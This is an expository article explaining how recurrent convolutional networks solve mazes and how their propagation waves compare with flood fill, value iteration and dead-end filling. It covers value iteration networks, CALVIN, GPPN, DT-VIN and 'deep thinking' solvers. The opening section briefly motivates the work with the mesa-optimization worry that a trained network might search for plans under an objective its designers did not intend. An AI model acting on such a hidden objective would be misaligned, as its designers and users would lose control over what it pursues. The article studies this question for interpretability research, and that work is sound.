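# Value propagation and plan propagation in recurrent maze and Sokoban networks

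## How step-by-step local updates can solve a maze

A recurrent convolutional network applies a small computation at every square of a grid, then repeats it on the result many times. Some of these networks solve mazes, and another plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled floor onto target squares. Each square receives numbers only from nearby squares, so information about a distant goal spreads across the board gradually, in waves. The best-studied examples are value iteration networks, the "deep thinking" maze solvers and a Sokoban agent called DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM). Their waves look much like those of value iteration, a classical planning algorithm in which the value of a goal spreads outward to the squares around it. This similarity suggests that a trained network might plan in the same way.

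Much of the interest in whether trained networks learn search comes from a safety concern. A network that searches through possible plans needs an objective to score them by, and training may leave it with a different objective from the one its designers intended. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, not on its input-output behaviour.

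A recurrent convolutional network can implement at least three quite different procedures for solving mazes, so solving them well does not show which procedure it uses.

### A grid, a local rule and repetition

A maze on a grid is a graph, meaning a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. Every open square is a node, and an edge joins any two open squares that share a side. Solving the maze means finding a chain of edges from the start to the goal. Here is a maze with six open squares, small enough to work through by hand (the # marks are walls):

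```
A B C D
# E # #
# F # #
```

A is the start and D is the goal. The corridor A-B-C-D is the solution, and B-E-F is a side branch that leads nowhere.

A convolutional network represents a board like this as a stack of channels. A channel is one two-dimensional map of numbers, with one number per grid square. One input channel might hold 1 at every wall and 0 elsewhere, and another might hold 1 at the goal only. A convolution computes a new channel from the existing ones. At each square it takes the numbers in a small surrounding patch, often three squares by three, multiplies them by a fixed set of weights (the kernel) and adds up the products. A simple nonlinear function then acts on the sum. For a single output channel, the formula that Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, give comes to

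$$h_{i',j'} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{l,i,j} W_{l,i,j}\,X_{l,\,i'-i,\,j'-j}\Big)$$

where X holds the input channels, l runs over those channels, i and j run over the positions in the patch, W holds the weights and σ is the nonlinear function. The weights do not depend on the square (i′, j′). Every square follows the same rule, and anything that sets one square apart from another, such as a wall, has to come in through the channels.

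A recurrent network feeds its output back in as the next input and uses the same weights each time. Each application of the repeated block is an iteration, and the greatest distance information can travel in one iteration is the block's reach. A single convolution with a three-by-three kernel has a reach of one square, because each number can influence only the squares next to it. In *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata*, Earle, Togelius and colleagues (2023) study the simplest version of this design, a single convolutional layer applied repeatedly to a grid. They write some of its weights by hand, which makes it possible to say exactly what the repeated rule computes.

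### Breadth-first reachability

Breadth-first search finds which squares connect to the goal by spreading outward from it. *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (Veličković, Ying and colleagues, 2019) describes this search as an update that every node performs simultaneously. Each node holds a single bit, which starts as 1 at the source and 0 everywhere else. At each step, a node's bit becomes 1 if any neighbour's bit is 1, and a bit that is already 1 stays 1.

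With D as the source, C turns to 1 at step 1, B at step 2, A and E at step 3, and F at step 4. A fifth step changes nothing. The wavefront is the moving boundary between the squares that information has reached and those it has not. Here it advances one square per step and splits at the junction B. The flood must end because bits only change from 0 to 1 and the maze has finitely many squares.

One convolution followed by a threshold can implement the whole rule. The convolution adds up the bits of a square and its four side neighbours, then subtracts 5 if the square is a wall. Its kernel has zeros in the corners because the maze allows no diagonal moves. The threshold outputs 1 if the total is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. For a whole number s, it equals max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1), the difference of two rectified linear units, which are among the most common nonlinear functions in neural networks.

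When A's bit turns to 1, it shows that a route exists but not which way it runs. At the end all six squares hold the same bit, so an agent at B can't tell from the finished map whether to move to C or E. The direction has to come from a record of when the flood reached each square. The hand-written network that Earle and colleagues describe keeps this record in a separate "age" channel, which counts the iterations since a flood first arrived at each square. It also runs two floods, one from the start and one from the goal. In the six-cell maze they first overlap at step 2, on B and C, and a path channel switches on there. The path then extends to any neighbour whose age is exactly one greater, meaning that the flood reached it one iteration earlier. This adds A and D but not E, which the flood reached after B. The network therefore spreads the floods outward and the path back along the route,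 using separate channels for the floods, their ages and the path.

Storing distances instead of bits would also work. Veličković and colleagues describe this update, the Bellman-Ford algorithm, alongside the flood. The source starts at distance 0 and every other node at infinity. Each node then repeatedly adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting edge, and takes the smallest sum if it is less than its current distance. If every edge has length 1, the distances from D are 1 for C, 2 for B, 3 for A and E, and 4 for F.

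### Value iteration

Value iteration comes from the theory of Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential choice. The model has states (here, squares), actions (moves), a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the action leads to state s′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count less the later it comes. The optimal value of a state is the largest expected total of discounted rewards that an agent can collect starting there.

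A Bellman backup resets a state's value to the best, over actions, of immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_n(s') \Big]$$

Value iteration repeats this backup at every state until the values stop changing. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Dynamic Programming*, describe the algorithm as the Bellman optimality equation turned into an update rule. The optimal values must satisfy this equation, and the algorithm repeatedly applies it to values that do not yet satisfy it.

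In the six-cell maze every move succeeds, so the sum over next states has a single term. The goal, D, has a fixed value of 1, there is no other reward, γ is 0.9, and every other cell starts at 0. Each backup then replaces the value of every cell except the goal with 0.9 times the largest value next to it. C becomes 0.9 at step 1, B becomes 0.81 at step 2, A and E become 0.729 at step 3, and F becomes 0.656 at step 4. An agent can then find its route by always moving to the highest-valued neighbour. From A it can only move to B. At B it chooses C, at 0.9, over A and E, both at 0.729, and from C it moves to D.

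Textbooks often treat the goal slightly differently. Sutton and Barto fix the value of a terminal state at 0, so the reward has to come from the move into the goal. With a reward of 1 for that move, C has value 1, B has 0.9, and A and E have 0.81. The value of every square except the goal is its earlier value divided by 0.9, and the best moves stay the same.

Value iteration converges to the same final values from any starting values because the discount factor γ is less than 1. Suppose two value maps differ by at most d at any state, and each receives one backup. For a given action, the rewards cancel, so the two scores differ by γ times an average of gaps no larger than d. The scores therefore differ by at most γd, and so do their maxima over actions. A backup cannot leave two different maps unchanged, because the largest gap between them must shrink. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees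 that one unchanged map exists, and after n backups the distance to it is at most γⁿ times the original distance.

In general the values only approach this limit, so Sutton and Barto stop once a full sweep changes them by less than a small threshold. In the six-cell maze, the values reach the limit after four steps because each move has a certain outcome, all values start at 0, and no square is more than four moves from D.

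The argument fails when γ is 1. Values that start at 0 then change to 1 in sequence, C first and then B, which matches breadth-first reachability at every step. The fixed point is also no longer unique. If every square except D starts at 5, the backup leaves them all at 5. When γ is 0.9, each value is 0.9 raised to the power of the square's distance from the goal, so the value map and the Bellman-Ford distances contain the same information on different scales. The algorithms are closely related, and in a maze with one goal and no other rewards, an observer who saw only the wavefront could not tell them apart.

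The outward wave also depends on the starting values. Suppose every square except D begins at 2. For the first seven steps, all five values fall by 10% per step, and nothing appears to spread from the goal. C then settles at 0.9 on step 8, B at 0.81 on step 9, A and E on step 10, and F on step 11. The final map is the same.

Tamar and colleagues run value iteration as a convolution by giving each action its own channel. The kernel weights represent discounted transition probabilities, and taking the maximum across the action channels produces the new values. Repeating the layer K times performs K steps of value iteration. For grid worlds, they chose K in proportion to the grid size so that information could travel from the goal to every other square. Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues (2018) point out in *Value Propagation Networks* that the necessary depth depends on the length of the shortest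 path. With only two iterations in the six-cell maze, A's value would still be 0.

Using the same kernel everywhere implies that a move has the same effect everywhere, which is false for a move into a wall. One remedy that Nardelli and colleagues propose gives each square a reward r and a propagation number p, with p near 0 where the square blocks movement. A square's new value is the larger of its old value and the largest value of r + p(v′ − r) among its neighbours, where v′ is a neighbour's value. With r set to 1 for D and 0 elsewhere, and p set to 0.9 on open squares and 0 on walls, this update yields the six values above. It also keeps D at 1 without a special rule, since no neighbour can raise it. Unlike the plain Bellman backup, though, it never lowers a value, so it could not have corrected the board that began at 2.

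### Dead-end filling

The remaining algorithm, dead-end filling, repeatedly closes every open cell that has only one open neighbour and is neither start nor goal, until only the path connecting them is left. It passes no information from the goal to other cells. Nayfeh (1993), in *Cellular Automata for Solving Mazes*, presented it to programmers as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same rule about their neighbours. In his version, an open cell other than the start or goal becomes a wall when at least three of the four cells beside it are walls.

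At step 1 only F qualifies, since its single open neighbour is E. Closing F leaves E with B as its only open neighbour, so E closes at step 2. B stays open because A and C are still open beside it. A and D each have one open neighbour, but they are exempt, because otherwise the rule would close the corridor from both ends. Filling ends after step 2, and the cells still open are the solution.

The rule never cuts the route because a path that passes through a cell enters from one neighbour and leaves by another, so a cell with a single open neighbour can only be an end of a path. Nayfeh also points out that cells change only from free to wall, which rules out oscillation. The process halts when a full pass closes no cells.

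This too fits in one convolution with a threshold, though the weights and threshold differ from those of the flood. Each open cell counts as 1 and each wall as 0. The update multiplies the cell's own number by four, adds the numbers of its four neighbours, and adds 2 if the cell is the start or the goal. The cell stays open if the total is at least 6, so F closes with a total of 5 and B stays open with 7.

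In a maze with loops, the filling method can leave unnecessary cells open. If the square below C, called G, is also open, then B, C, G and E form a ring. F still closes, but E now has both B and G beside it, so the filling stops with the detour through E and G still open. Value iteration still works, since G gets 0.81, E keeps 0.729, and an agent at B still prefers C. Nayfeh writes that the free cells left at the end denote the solution path or paths. This is correct in a maze without loops, where exactly one route joins any two cells, but not in some mazes with loops. For example, a blind alley that ends in a ring has no cell with only one open neighbour, so it stays open although no sensible route uses it.

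### Similar waves, different computations

Side by side, the three runs on the original six-cell maze look like this.

| Step | Squares with bit 1, flooding from D | New values, with D held at 1 | Cells still open in dead-end filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | all others 0 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 1 | C, D | C 0.9 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 2 | B, C, D | B 0.81 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E | A 0.729, E 0.729 | no change |
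| 4 | all six | F 0.656 | no change |
| 5 | no change | no change | no change |

In every column, the change moves to a neighbouring square at each step, partly because a convolution updates the whole board at once. The sample code in Nayfeh and the pseudocode in Sutton and Barto both overwrite cells one at a time during a scan, so some orders can give every square its final value in a single pass. Visiting the squares in the order C, B, A, E, F does this, for example.

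The side branch is the best place to observe because the waves cross it in opposite directions. Reachability and value enter at B and spread through E to F. Dead-end filling starts at the tip, F, and works back towards B, never touching the corridor. Recording activity in E and F would distinguish dead-end filling from the other two quite easily. It would be less useful for distinguishing a reachability flood from value iteration, since both start in the same place and spread at the same rate. An observer would tell those two apart by checking whether the numbers in the cells fall with distance from the goal.

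The methods also have different stopping conditions. A flood stops when it has reached every connected square, or earlier if the only question is whether it reaches A. Value iteration stops when its values satisfy an equation, and the values may rise or fall before then. Dead-end filling stops when no dead ends remain. A neural network can also stop after a number of iterations set by its designer, whether or not the computation has finished.

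At a junction, each procedure combines information from neighbouring cells differently. At B, the flood needs only one neighbour with bit 1, while value iteration takes the largest of three discounted values. Dead-end filling counts the open neighbours and compares the count with two. How a network combines messages affects its accuracy even when it is explicitly trained to follow an algorithm. Veličković and colleagues trained networks on 20-node graphs to imitate the steps of breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, then tested them on 100-node graphs. Averaged over all steps, networks that took the maximum of incoming messages picked the correct next node on the shortest path 90.91% of the time, compared with 44.24% for those that averaged the messages and 37.97% for those that summed them.

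We don't know in advance which of these procedures a trained network follows, if any, so we ask the same questions about each procedure: what the number at a square represents, where the spreading starts, how a square combines competing signals, and what makes the spreading stop.

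## Value iteration networks: planners built from convolutions

In a value iteration network (VIN), the designer decides in advance that each square combines competing signals by taking their maximum and that the signals stop spreading after a fixed number of iterations. Training determines where the signals start and what the numbers represent.

### From a map to a move

Tamar and colleagues built the VIN around a simplified planning problem with its own rewards and transitions, which need not match those of the real task. For their grid worlds, one input channel marks the obstacles and another marks the goal.

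1. A small convolutional network turns the input into a reward map, with one number per square.
2. A convolution combines the reward map with the current value map, which starts at zero everywhere. It produces one channel per action, called a Q channel. The number in that channel at a given square is the score for taking that action there.
3. The largest score at each square becomes the square's new value.
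4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat K times with the same weights.
5. A final layer reads the scores at the agent's own square and converts them into a probability for each of eight possible moves.

Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018), in *Gated Path Planning Networks*, write steps 2 and 3 as

$$\bar Q^{(k)}_{a,i',j'} = \sum_{i,j}\Big(W^{R}_{a,i,j}\,\bar R_{i'-i,\,j'-j} + W^{V}_{a,i,j}\,\bar V^{(k-1)}_{i'-i,\,j'-j}\Big), \qquad \bar V^{(k)}_{i',j'} = \max_a \bar Q^{(k)}_{a,i',j'}$$

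where R̄ is the reward map, V̄ is the value map, a is the action, and the two W's are kernels. Each part has a counterpart in the Bellman backup.

| Bellman backup | VIN |
|---|---|
| Reward $R(s,a)$ | The kernel $W^R$ for action a, applied to the reward map |
| Discounted probability $\gamma P(s'\mid s,a)$ | The weight in $W^V$ for action a at the offset from s to s′ |
| Sum over next states | Sum over a three-by-three patch |
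| Maximum over actions | Maximum over Q channels |
| Repetition until the values stop changing | K iterations |

For a move north-west that always succeeds, the ideal value kernel has γ in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. Tamar and colleagues initialized the kernels with such weights in an experiment on steering a particle with continuous forces, because they had few training maps. In the grid worlds, they learned the weights without this initialization.

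The architecture does not force the trained weights to match the left-hand column. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, point out that the kernel weights need not be probabilities or sum to one. The proof that value iteration converges relies on averaging and discounting, so it does not cover arbitrary weights. The channels also do not correspond one-to-one with moves, since Tamar and colleagues used ten Q channels for eight moves. Because rewards and values pass through separate kernels, a channel could take its reward from one neighbour and its value from another. Ishida and Henriques (2021), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, count this among the ways a VIN departs from value iteration on a grid.

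### Walls as expensive floor

A more serious departure is that the network uses the same kernel at every square, so it cannot represent a wall as impassable. It can only make the wall unattractive by giving wall squares a low reward, and it learns to do this in training. A learned reward map plotted by Tamar and colleagues was very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else.

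The six-cell maze shows the consequences even with ideal weights. Suppose each channel represents one of the four moves, and its score is the reward of the square the move enters plus 0.9 times that square's value. The reward is 1 at D, −1 at walls and 0 elsewhere. After one iteration C has value 1, but so does the wall square directly below D, because a move up from there would also enter D. By iteration 3, C's value has risen to 1.81, because the episode doesn't end at D and the agent could step off the goal and return for a second reward.

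The values converge to 5.26 at C, 4.74 at B and D, 4.26 at A and E, and 3.84 at F. The wall square below D ties with C for the highest value on the board, but the best-scoring move from every open square except the goal is still correct.

This depends on the detours being short. Suppose that a larger maze has an open square just below that wall, and that the open route from there to D takes six moves. The first step of the legal route scores 3.11, while moving up into the wall scores −1 + 0.9 × 5.26, or 3.74, so the agent walks into the wall. A harsher penalty would fix this case. Nardelli and colleagues observe that some penalty is always large enough for maps of a fixed size, but a penalty learned on small maps may fail on bigger ones, where detours can be much longer. For example, if the penalty is 0.01 for each ordinary move and 1 for entering a wall, with no discounting, then cutting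 through one wall square scores higher whenever the open route is more than 99 moves longer.

### Results on maps with scattered obstacles

Tamar and colleagues trained their main grid-world networks by imitation. They generated 5,000 maps with randomly placed obstacles and computed seven shortest paths on each. At every square along a path, the network had to predict the next move. The error signal passes back through all K iterations to the kernels and the reward map, so the network needs no labels for rewards, values or transitions.

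"Value Iteration Networks" compares the VIN with two networks that have no repeated planning step. One is an ordinary convolutional network with five layers. The other is a fully convolutional network whose first kernel spans the whole map, so information from the goal can reach any square in one layer. A run counts as a success if the agent reaches the goal without hitting an obstacle.

| Grid | K | VIN | Ordinary convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
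|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 10 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 20 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28 × 28 | 36 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest grid, the fully convolutional network had a lower prediction loss on single moves than the VIN (0.09 against 0.11), yet it failed about eight times as often. Tamar and colleagues explain that the VIN's errors fall on less important parts of the route.

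To test whether sharing weights across iterations matters, they also trained a version with separate weights for each of the K iterations. On 16 × 16 maps, success fell from 99.3% to 95.6%, and from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of the training data. Sharing weights clearly helps, but the version with separate weights still solved more than 90% of maps, even though it can apply a different rule at every iteration, which value iteration never does.

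Reinforcement learning, in which the network receives rewards for its own moves and sees no example paths, was harder. The VIN reached the goal on 82.5% of 16 × 16 maps, while the ordinary convolutional network reached it on 33.1%, even with twice as many training iterations.

Mazes constantly force long detours, which scattered obstacles rarely do. Ishida and Henriques first reproduced the near-perfect results and then trained VINs on 15 × 15 mazes, which are slightly smaller than the 16 × 16 maps. The success rate on the mazes averaged 75.6%, with a standard deviation of 20.6 points over three runs. The rate may also have been lower because they trained on only 4,000 example paths and required the agent to signal its arrival with a separate "done" action.

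### Correct moves without correct values

The training loss compares moves, and many different value maps produce the same moves. Suppose every number in the reward map is ten times larger. The value map starts at zero, and both the convolution and the maximum preserve positive scaling, so every Q score is also ten times larger at every iteration. If the final layer's weights are a tenth as large, the output probabilities do not change. Both networks have the same loss, so training on it does not favor either set of values.

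A change of scale is harmless, but the loss also leaves larger errors uncorrected. The example paths never pass through walls, so a wrong value inside a wall affects the loss only if it changes a predicted move on some path. Ishida and Henriques describe a similar ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, because many reward functions can explain the same trajectory.

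Tamar and colleagues present a picture of the value map as evidence that the network learns values. The map peaks at the goal, and its gradient leads around the obstacles towards it. This is good evidence that the map is useful for navigation, but weaker evidence that its numbers are values in the strict sense, because other quantities that decrease with distance from the goal would look much the same.

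Ishida and Henriques tested the learned scores more directly by checking, at each square of their mazes, whether every valid move scored higher than every move into a wall. This was false for 24.6% of the squares. They attribute the problem to the network taking the maximum over all actions at every square, including impossible ones. Value can then spread through a wall from a square that the agent could not reach by that move.

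Their VIN agents also often stopped moving, trapped at peaks in the value map away from the goal. (Ishida and Henriques call these traps local minima in one place and a local maximum in another, but an agent that moves towards higher values gets stuck at a maximum.) Such peaks prove that the map does not hold the maze's true values. In a maze with one rewarded goal, the true value of each open square other than the goal is γ times that of its best neighbour, so that neighbour's value is always higher. In a harder version of the task, where the agent has an orientation and sees only part of the maze, they found some of the higher values inside obstacle cells.

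### Letting propagation depend on the square

The repair that Ishida and Henriques propose, called CALVIN, splits the transition model in two. A motion model P̂ describes where each action leads and stays the same across the board. A second network looks at the map and predicts Â(s, a), a number between 0 and 1 for whether action a is available at square s. The update becomes

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\hat A(s,a)\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'-s\mid a)\,V(s')$$

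If Â is 0, no value passes through the move, and R(s, a) reduces to a learned penalty for an illegal action. The "done" action leads to a separate success state and receives no value from further moves, so the agent cannot collect the goal reward repeatedly. CALVIN solved 99.0% of the 15 × 15 mazes, and the share of squares where some illegal move outscored a legal one fell to 1.6%.

Ishida and Henriques also added two terms to the loss, both computed from the same example paths. One compares the motion model's predictions with the displacement that followed each action, and the other trains the availability scores to match the expert's moves. In mazes that the agent had to explore while seeing only two cells in any direction, the full method succeeded 92.2% of the time. Success fell to 84.1% without the availability term and to 8.3% without the motion term. In this setting, the network needed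 direct training on transitions even though its architecture included a transition model.

Nardelli and colleagues attach the information to squares instead of actions, using the propagation number described earlier. They compare two versions, both trained with reinforcement learning. VProp can also represent an obstacle through negative rewards. MVProp passes on only positive rewards, so it can block a square only by setting its propagation number close to zero.

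| Map | VIN | VProp | MVProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16, from the original VIN test set | 63.6% | 94.4% | 100% |
| 32 × 32 | 15.6% | 68.8% | 100% |
| 64 × 64 | 4.0% | 53.2% | 100% |

These figures are averages over five training runs, and VProp's results varied widely on the two larger map sizes. Hitting a wall ended the episode, so a single badly ranked move was enough to fail. VProp performed worse as the maps grew, but MVProp, which has no negative rewards to rely on, did not. This supports their account of the fault.

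### Replacing the maximum

Lee and colleagues drew a different lesson from the VIN's difficulties. They regard the VIN as an ordinary recurrent network with some odd restrictions: it stores only one number per square, uses a three-by-three kernel and has a maximum as its nonlinear function. Their Gated Path Planning Network (GPPN) removes all of these. It stores a vector of 150 numbers for each square and updates it with an LSTM, a standard recurrent unit whose gates control how much old memory to keep and how much new input to add.

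On 15 × 15 mazes with four possible moves, the GPPN found a shortest path from 99.2% of squares, compared with 93.9% for the best VIN. It also performed better with large kernels. With an 11 × 11 kernel, which has a reach of five squares, the GPPN scored 93.0% after five iterations. The best VIN needed twenty iterations to reach a similar score.

With 10,000 training mazes, the GPPN scored 97.8% and the VIN 90.3%, a wider gap than with more data. Lee and colleagues had expected the VIN's built-in resemblance to value iteration to help most when training data was scarce. They suggest that this structure may not help the network generalise, or that the VIN may be so hard to train that the benefit never appears.

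Their own figures give some support to the second explanation. With three-by-three kernels, a VIN trained with 20 iterations found shortest paths from 93.4% of squares, but one trained with 30 iterations found them from only 71.2%. In exact value iteration with a discount below 1, ten more backups bring the values closer to the optimum, so the drop must come from the learned weights. The CALVIN results are also evidence against dismissing structure altogether. On the mazes of Ishida and Henriques, the GPPN solved 91.3%, better than the VIN but worse than CALVIN, whose update is more constrained than the GPPN's and closer to true value iteration. The VIN probably did worse because it modelled walls poorly and its training was unstable, not because it used Bellman backups as such.

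The GPPN has no channel reserved for value and takes no maximum over actions, yet it beat the VIN on the kind of task the VIN was designed for. A high success rate on mazes is therefore not evidence that a network runs value iteration.

### Paths of more than a thousand steps

Since distant squares need many iterations, Tamar and colleagues tried to reduce the number by first planning on a map at half the resolution. This raised success on 28 × 28 grids from 97% to 98.1%, with 16 iterations instead of 36. More recent work has mostly added iterations. Each iteration is a layer of the network during training, and gradients tend to vanish or explode when they pass back through very many layers. *Highway Value Iteration Networks* (2024) introduced Highway VIN, a variant that trains effectively with hundreds of layers.

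Wang and colleagues scaled the VIN to 5,000 layers by making three changes. First, the transition kernel depends on the square. One convolutional layer computes a separate kernel for each position from the local patch of the maze. With four actions, this takes 324 weights, compared with 36 for a single shared kernel. The original VIN design allowed map-dependent transitions, but Tamar and colleagues did not use them in their grid worlds.

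The second change passes the kernel weights through a softmax, so they are positive and sum to one, like probabilities. Without it, a 600-layer network failed on every task because its gradients exploded.

The third change is to apply the loss at every tenth layer from layer l onwards, where l is the length of the shortest path, rather than only at the last layer. The network therefore has to output the correct move soon after information from the goal could first arrive, and keep outputting it in later layers. This requires knowing l for each training example, which is easy with solved mazes but not in general.

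The resulting network, DT-VIN, kept working at distances where its predecessors failed completely.

| Maze | Shortest path length | VIN | GPPN | Highway VIN | DT-VIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 × 35 | 1–100 | 68.4% | 95.7% | 90.7% | 100% |
| 35 × 35 | 100–200 | 0% | 0.4% | 65.5% | 99.99% |
| 35 × 35 | 200–300 | 0% | 0% | 54.4% | 99.8% |
| 100 × 100 | 1–600 | 45.1% | 75.7% | 69.1% | 99.98% |
| 100 × 100 | 600–1,200 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.6% |
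| 100 × 100 | 1,200–1,800 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88.7% |

Limited depth alone explains some of the zeros in the bottom row. Memory limits kept the GPPN to 600 layers on the largest mazes. Its kernels were at most five squares wide, so each layer could carry information at most two squares, and information from the goal could travel only about 1,200 squares in total. Wang and colleagues also tried the VIN with 5,000 layers, and it did no better than with 600, so depth alone does not explain its failures. When they put the shared kernel back into DT-VIN, its performance dropped sharply.

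With a discount of 0.9, a goal worth 1 would have a value of about 10⁻⁵⁵ at a square 1,200 moves away, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use. A value map that guides an agent over such a distance has to discount far less per step or add up a penalty for each move. Success rates depend only on the route, so they can't be used to tell which of these a trained network does.

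The 2025 version of the paper, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, extends the tests to continuous control and the navigation of a lunar rover. *Information-Based Value Iteration Networks for Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different limitation, the assumption that the agent knows where it is. Its network, VI²N, first computes a value for each square in the usual way. It then runs a second set of Bellman backups over pairs of squares that the agent might be occupying. If the agent could tell two squares apart from its observations, the pair starts with the average of their values. All other pairs start with the lowest possible reward. Value therefore spreads from places where the agent can find out its position, and the agent goes there before heading for the goal.

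Chen and colleagues report better navigation than an earlier network that assumes all uncertainty vanishes after the first step. They call the resulting maps interpretable because the maps highlight both rewarding and informative locations. As with the original VIN, a map can highlight the right locations without containing the correct values.

### Known form, unknown content

*Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) gives the usual description of a VIN, as a recurrent convolutional network whose kernels approximate transition and reward models. The design makes this possible, but whether a particular trained network does it depends on its weights. This is unusually easy to investigate, because the architecture fixes which channel is supposed to hold the values and which weights are supposed to be transitions. An observer can check whether each value kernel concentrates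 its weight on one neighbour, whether values fall steadily with distance from the goal along open floor, and whether any peak appears elsewhere. These checks are much harder to apply to a maze network whose channels have no assigned roles, because the observer must first find out which channel, if any, holds something like a value.

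## Recurrent networks that solve larger mazes by running longer

The "deep thinking" maze solvers are ordinary convolutional networks with one block that repeats. They have no reward map, no channel for each action and no maximum over moves, and training alone determines what their channels hold. They attracted attention because, after training on small mazes, they can solve much larger ones by running for more iterations.

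### From an image to a map of the path

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) defines the task. The input is a colour image of a maze, with black walls and the two ends marked in red and green. The output is a map of the same size, with 1 on every pixel of the path between the ends and 0 everywhere else. The network classifies each pixel separately, and an answer counts as correct only if every pixel is correct. These networks have to produce the entire route at once, without indicating its direction, whereas a value iteration network chooses one move at a time.

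A depth-first search generates the mazes, starting with a wall around every cell and removing walls as it visits the cells. The finished mazes have no loops, so the shortest path in the label is also the only path, and training never required a network to pick the shorter of two routes.

The training set contains 50,000 mazes of size 9 × 9. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* that this size counts walls as well as cells. A 9 × 9 maze is a 5 × 5 lattice of cells, and each square between two neighbouring cells is either a wall or an opening. Connecting 25 cells without a loop takes 24 openings, so 49 of the 81 squares are open. The images have more pixels than the mazes have squares. The online post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* shows a 33 × 33 maze as a 72 × 72 pixel image,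 which is consistent with two pixels per square plus a border.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested their networks on 13 × 13 mazes. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the mazes in 20 iterations. With five more iterations at test time and no change to the weights, they solved more than 70%.

This result depended on reading the output at the right iteration. Schwarzschild and colleagues used the iteration with the highest confidence, averaged over all pixels. In one illustrated maze, a network trained with six iterations had marked two routes leaving the red square by iteration 4. Its output matched the solution at iterations 7 and 8, but a few pixels flipped at iteration 9, so it no longer matched.

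### Recall and the progressive loss

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this deterioration "overthinking" and propose two changes to prevent it. They write the original design as

$$f(x;m) = h\big(r^m(p(x))\big)$$

where x is the maze image and m is the number of iterations. The function p is a single convolution that turns the image into 128 channels. The repeated block r has four convolutions, with skip connections that add earlier numbers back to later ones, so each pass computes a correction to what it received. At the end, h uses three more convolutions to turn the channels into a path map.

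In this design the maze enters only once, through p. After that the channels have to carry both the maze and the partial solution through every iteration, and if they lose track of a wall, they have no way to recover it. The remedy, which Bansal and colleagues call recall, feeds the maze image in again each time:

$$\phi_k = r([\phi_{k-1},\, x])$$

φ is the network's state, the values in all its channels, and the brackets mean that the image is added to the state as extra channels. An additional convolution reduces the result back to 128 channels. Value iteration networks similarly use the reward map in every backup.

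The other change concerns training. Ordinary training runs the block for a fixed 30 iterations and scores only the final output. A network can do well on this with behaviour tied to particular iterations, such as a clean-up that happens only near the thirtieth, and such behaviour would be useless in a run of 1,000. The progressive loss discourages it. For each batch of mazes, with m set to 30, the algorithm is:

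1. Pick a random number n from 0 to m − 1, and a random number k from 1 to m − n.
2. Run the network for n iterations without tracking gradients.
3. Run it for k more iterations from the state it has reached, and compare the output with the solution. The error signal passes back through these k iterations only.
4. Separately, run all m iterations from the beginning and compute the ordinary loss.
5. Add the two losses, with weight α on the progressive loss and 1 − α on the ordinary one, and update the network's weights.

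The n untracked iterations only supply a starting state, so training favours a block that improves a partial solution regardless of how many iterations produced it. Of the weights Bansal and colleagues tried for mazes, 0.01 worked best. For another task, computing the running parities of a bit string, they used a weight of 1, which drops the ordinary loss.

### From 9 × 9 to 801 × 801

All the networks in this table trained on 9 × 9 mazes. The figures are peak accuracies, averaged over several training runs.

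| Network | 13 × 13 mazes | 59 × 59 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| No recall, ordinary loss | 85.6% | 0% |
| No recall, progressive loss | 86.1% | 0% |
| Recall, ordinary loss | 99.9% | 82.7% ± 15.1 |
| Recall, progressive loss | 99.9% | 97.3% ± 0.7 |

Recall makes the difference between success and complete failure on the large mazes. The benefit of the progressive loss is less certain. The average is almost 15 points higher with it, but results without it vary by just as much, so it may mainly prevent occasional bad training runs. Bansal and colleagues excluded networks that did not reach 99% training accuracy, which removed one in five of the maze networks with recall.

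The networks without recall solved most 13 × 13 mazes but no 59 × 59 mazes, so success at one size is a poor guide to success at larger sizes. Networks trained with a variant of the loss that put more weight on later iterations, to penalize long run times, solved 93.8% of 33 × 33 mazes but also none at 59 × 59.

On 201 × 201 mazes, which have about 500 times as many squares as the training mazes, the networks with both changes solved 74 out of 100. The exact-match rule understates their accuracy, since 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464 and the other six had at most seven.

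The largest example is a single 801 × 801 maze. The paper's main text gives 20,000 iterations for it, but the figure caption gives 10,000. Both equate the run to 100,004 convolutional layers. With recall, each iteration uses five convolutions, and p and h add four more in total, so 20,000 is the correct number.

### Erasing and swapping the state

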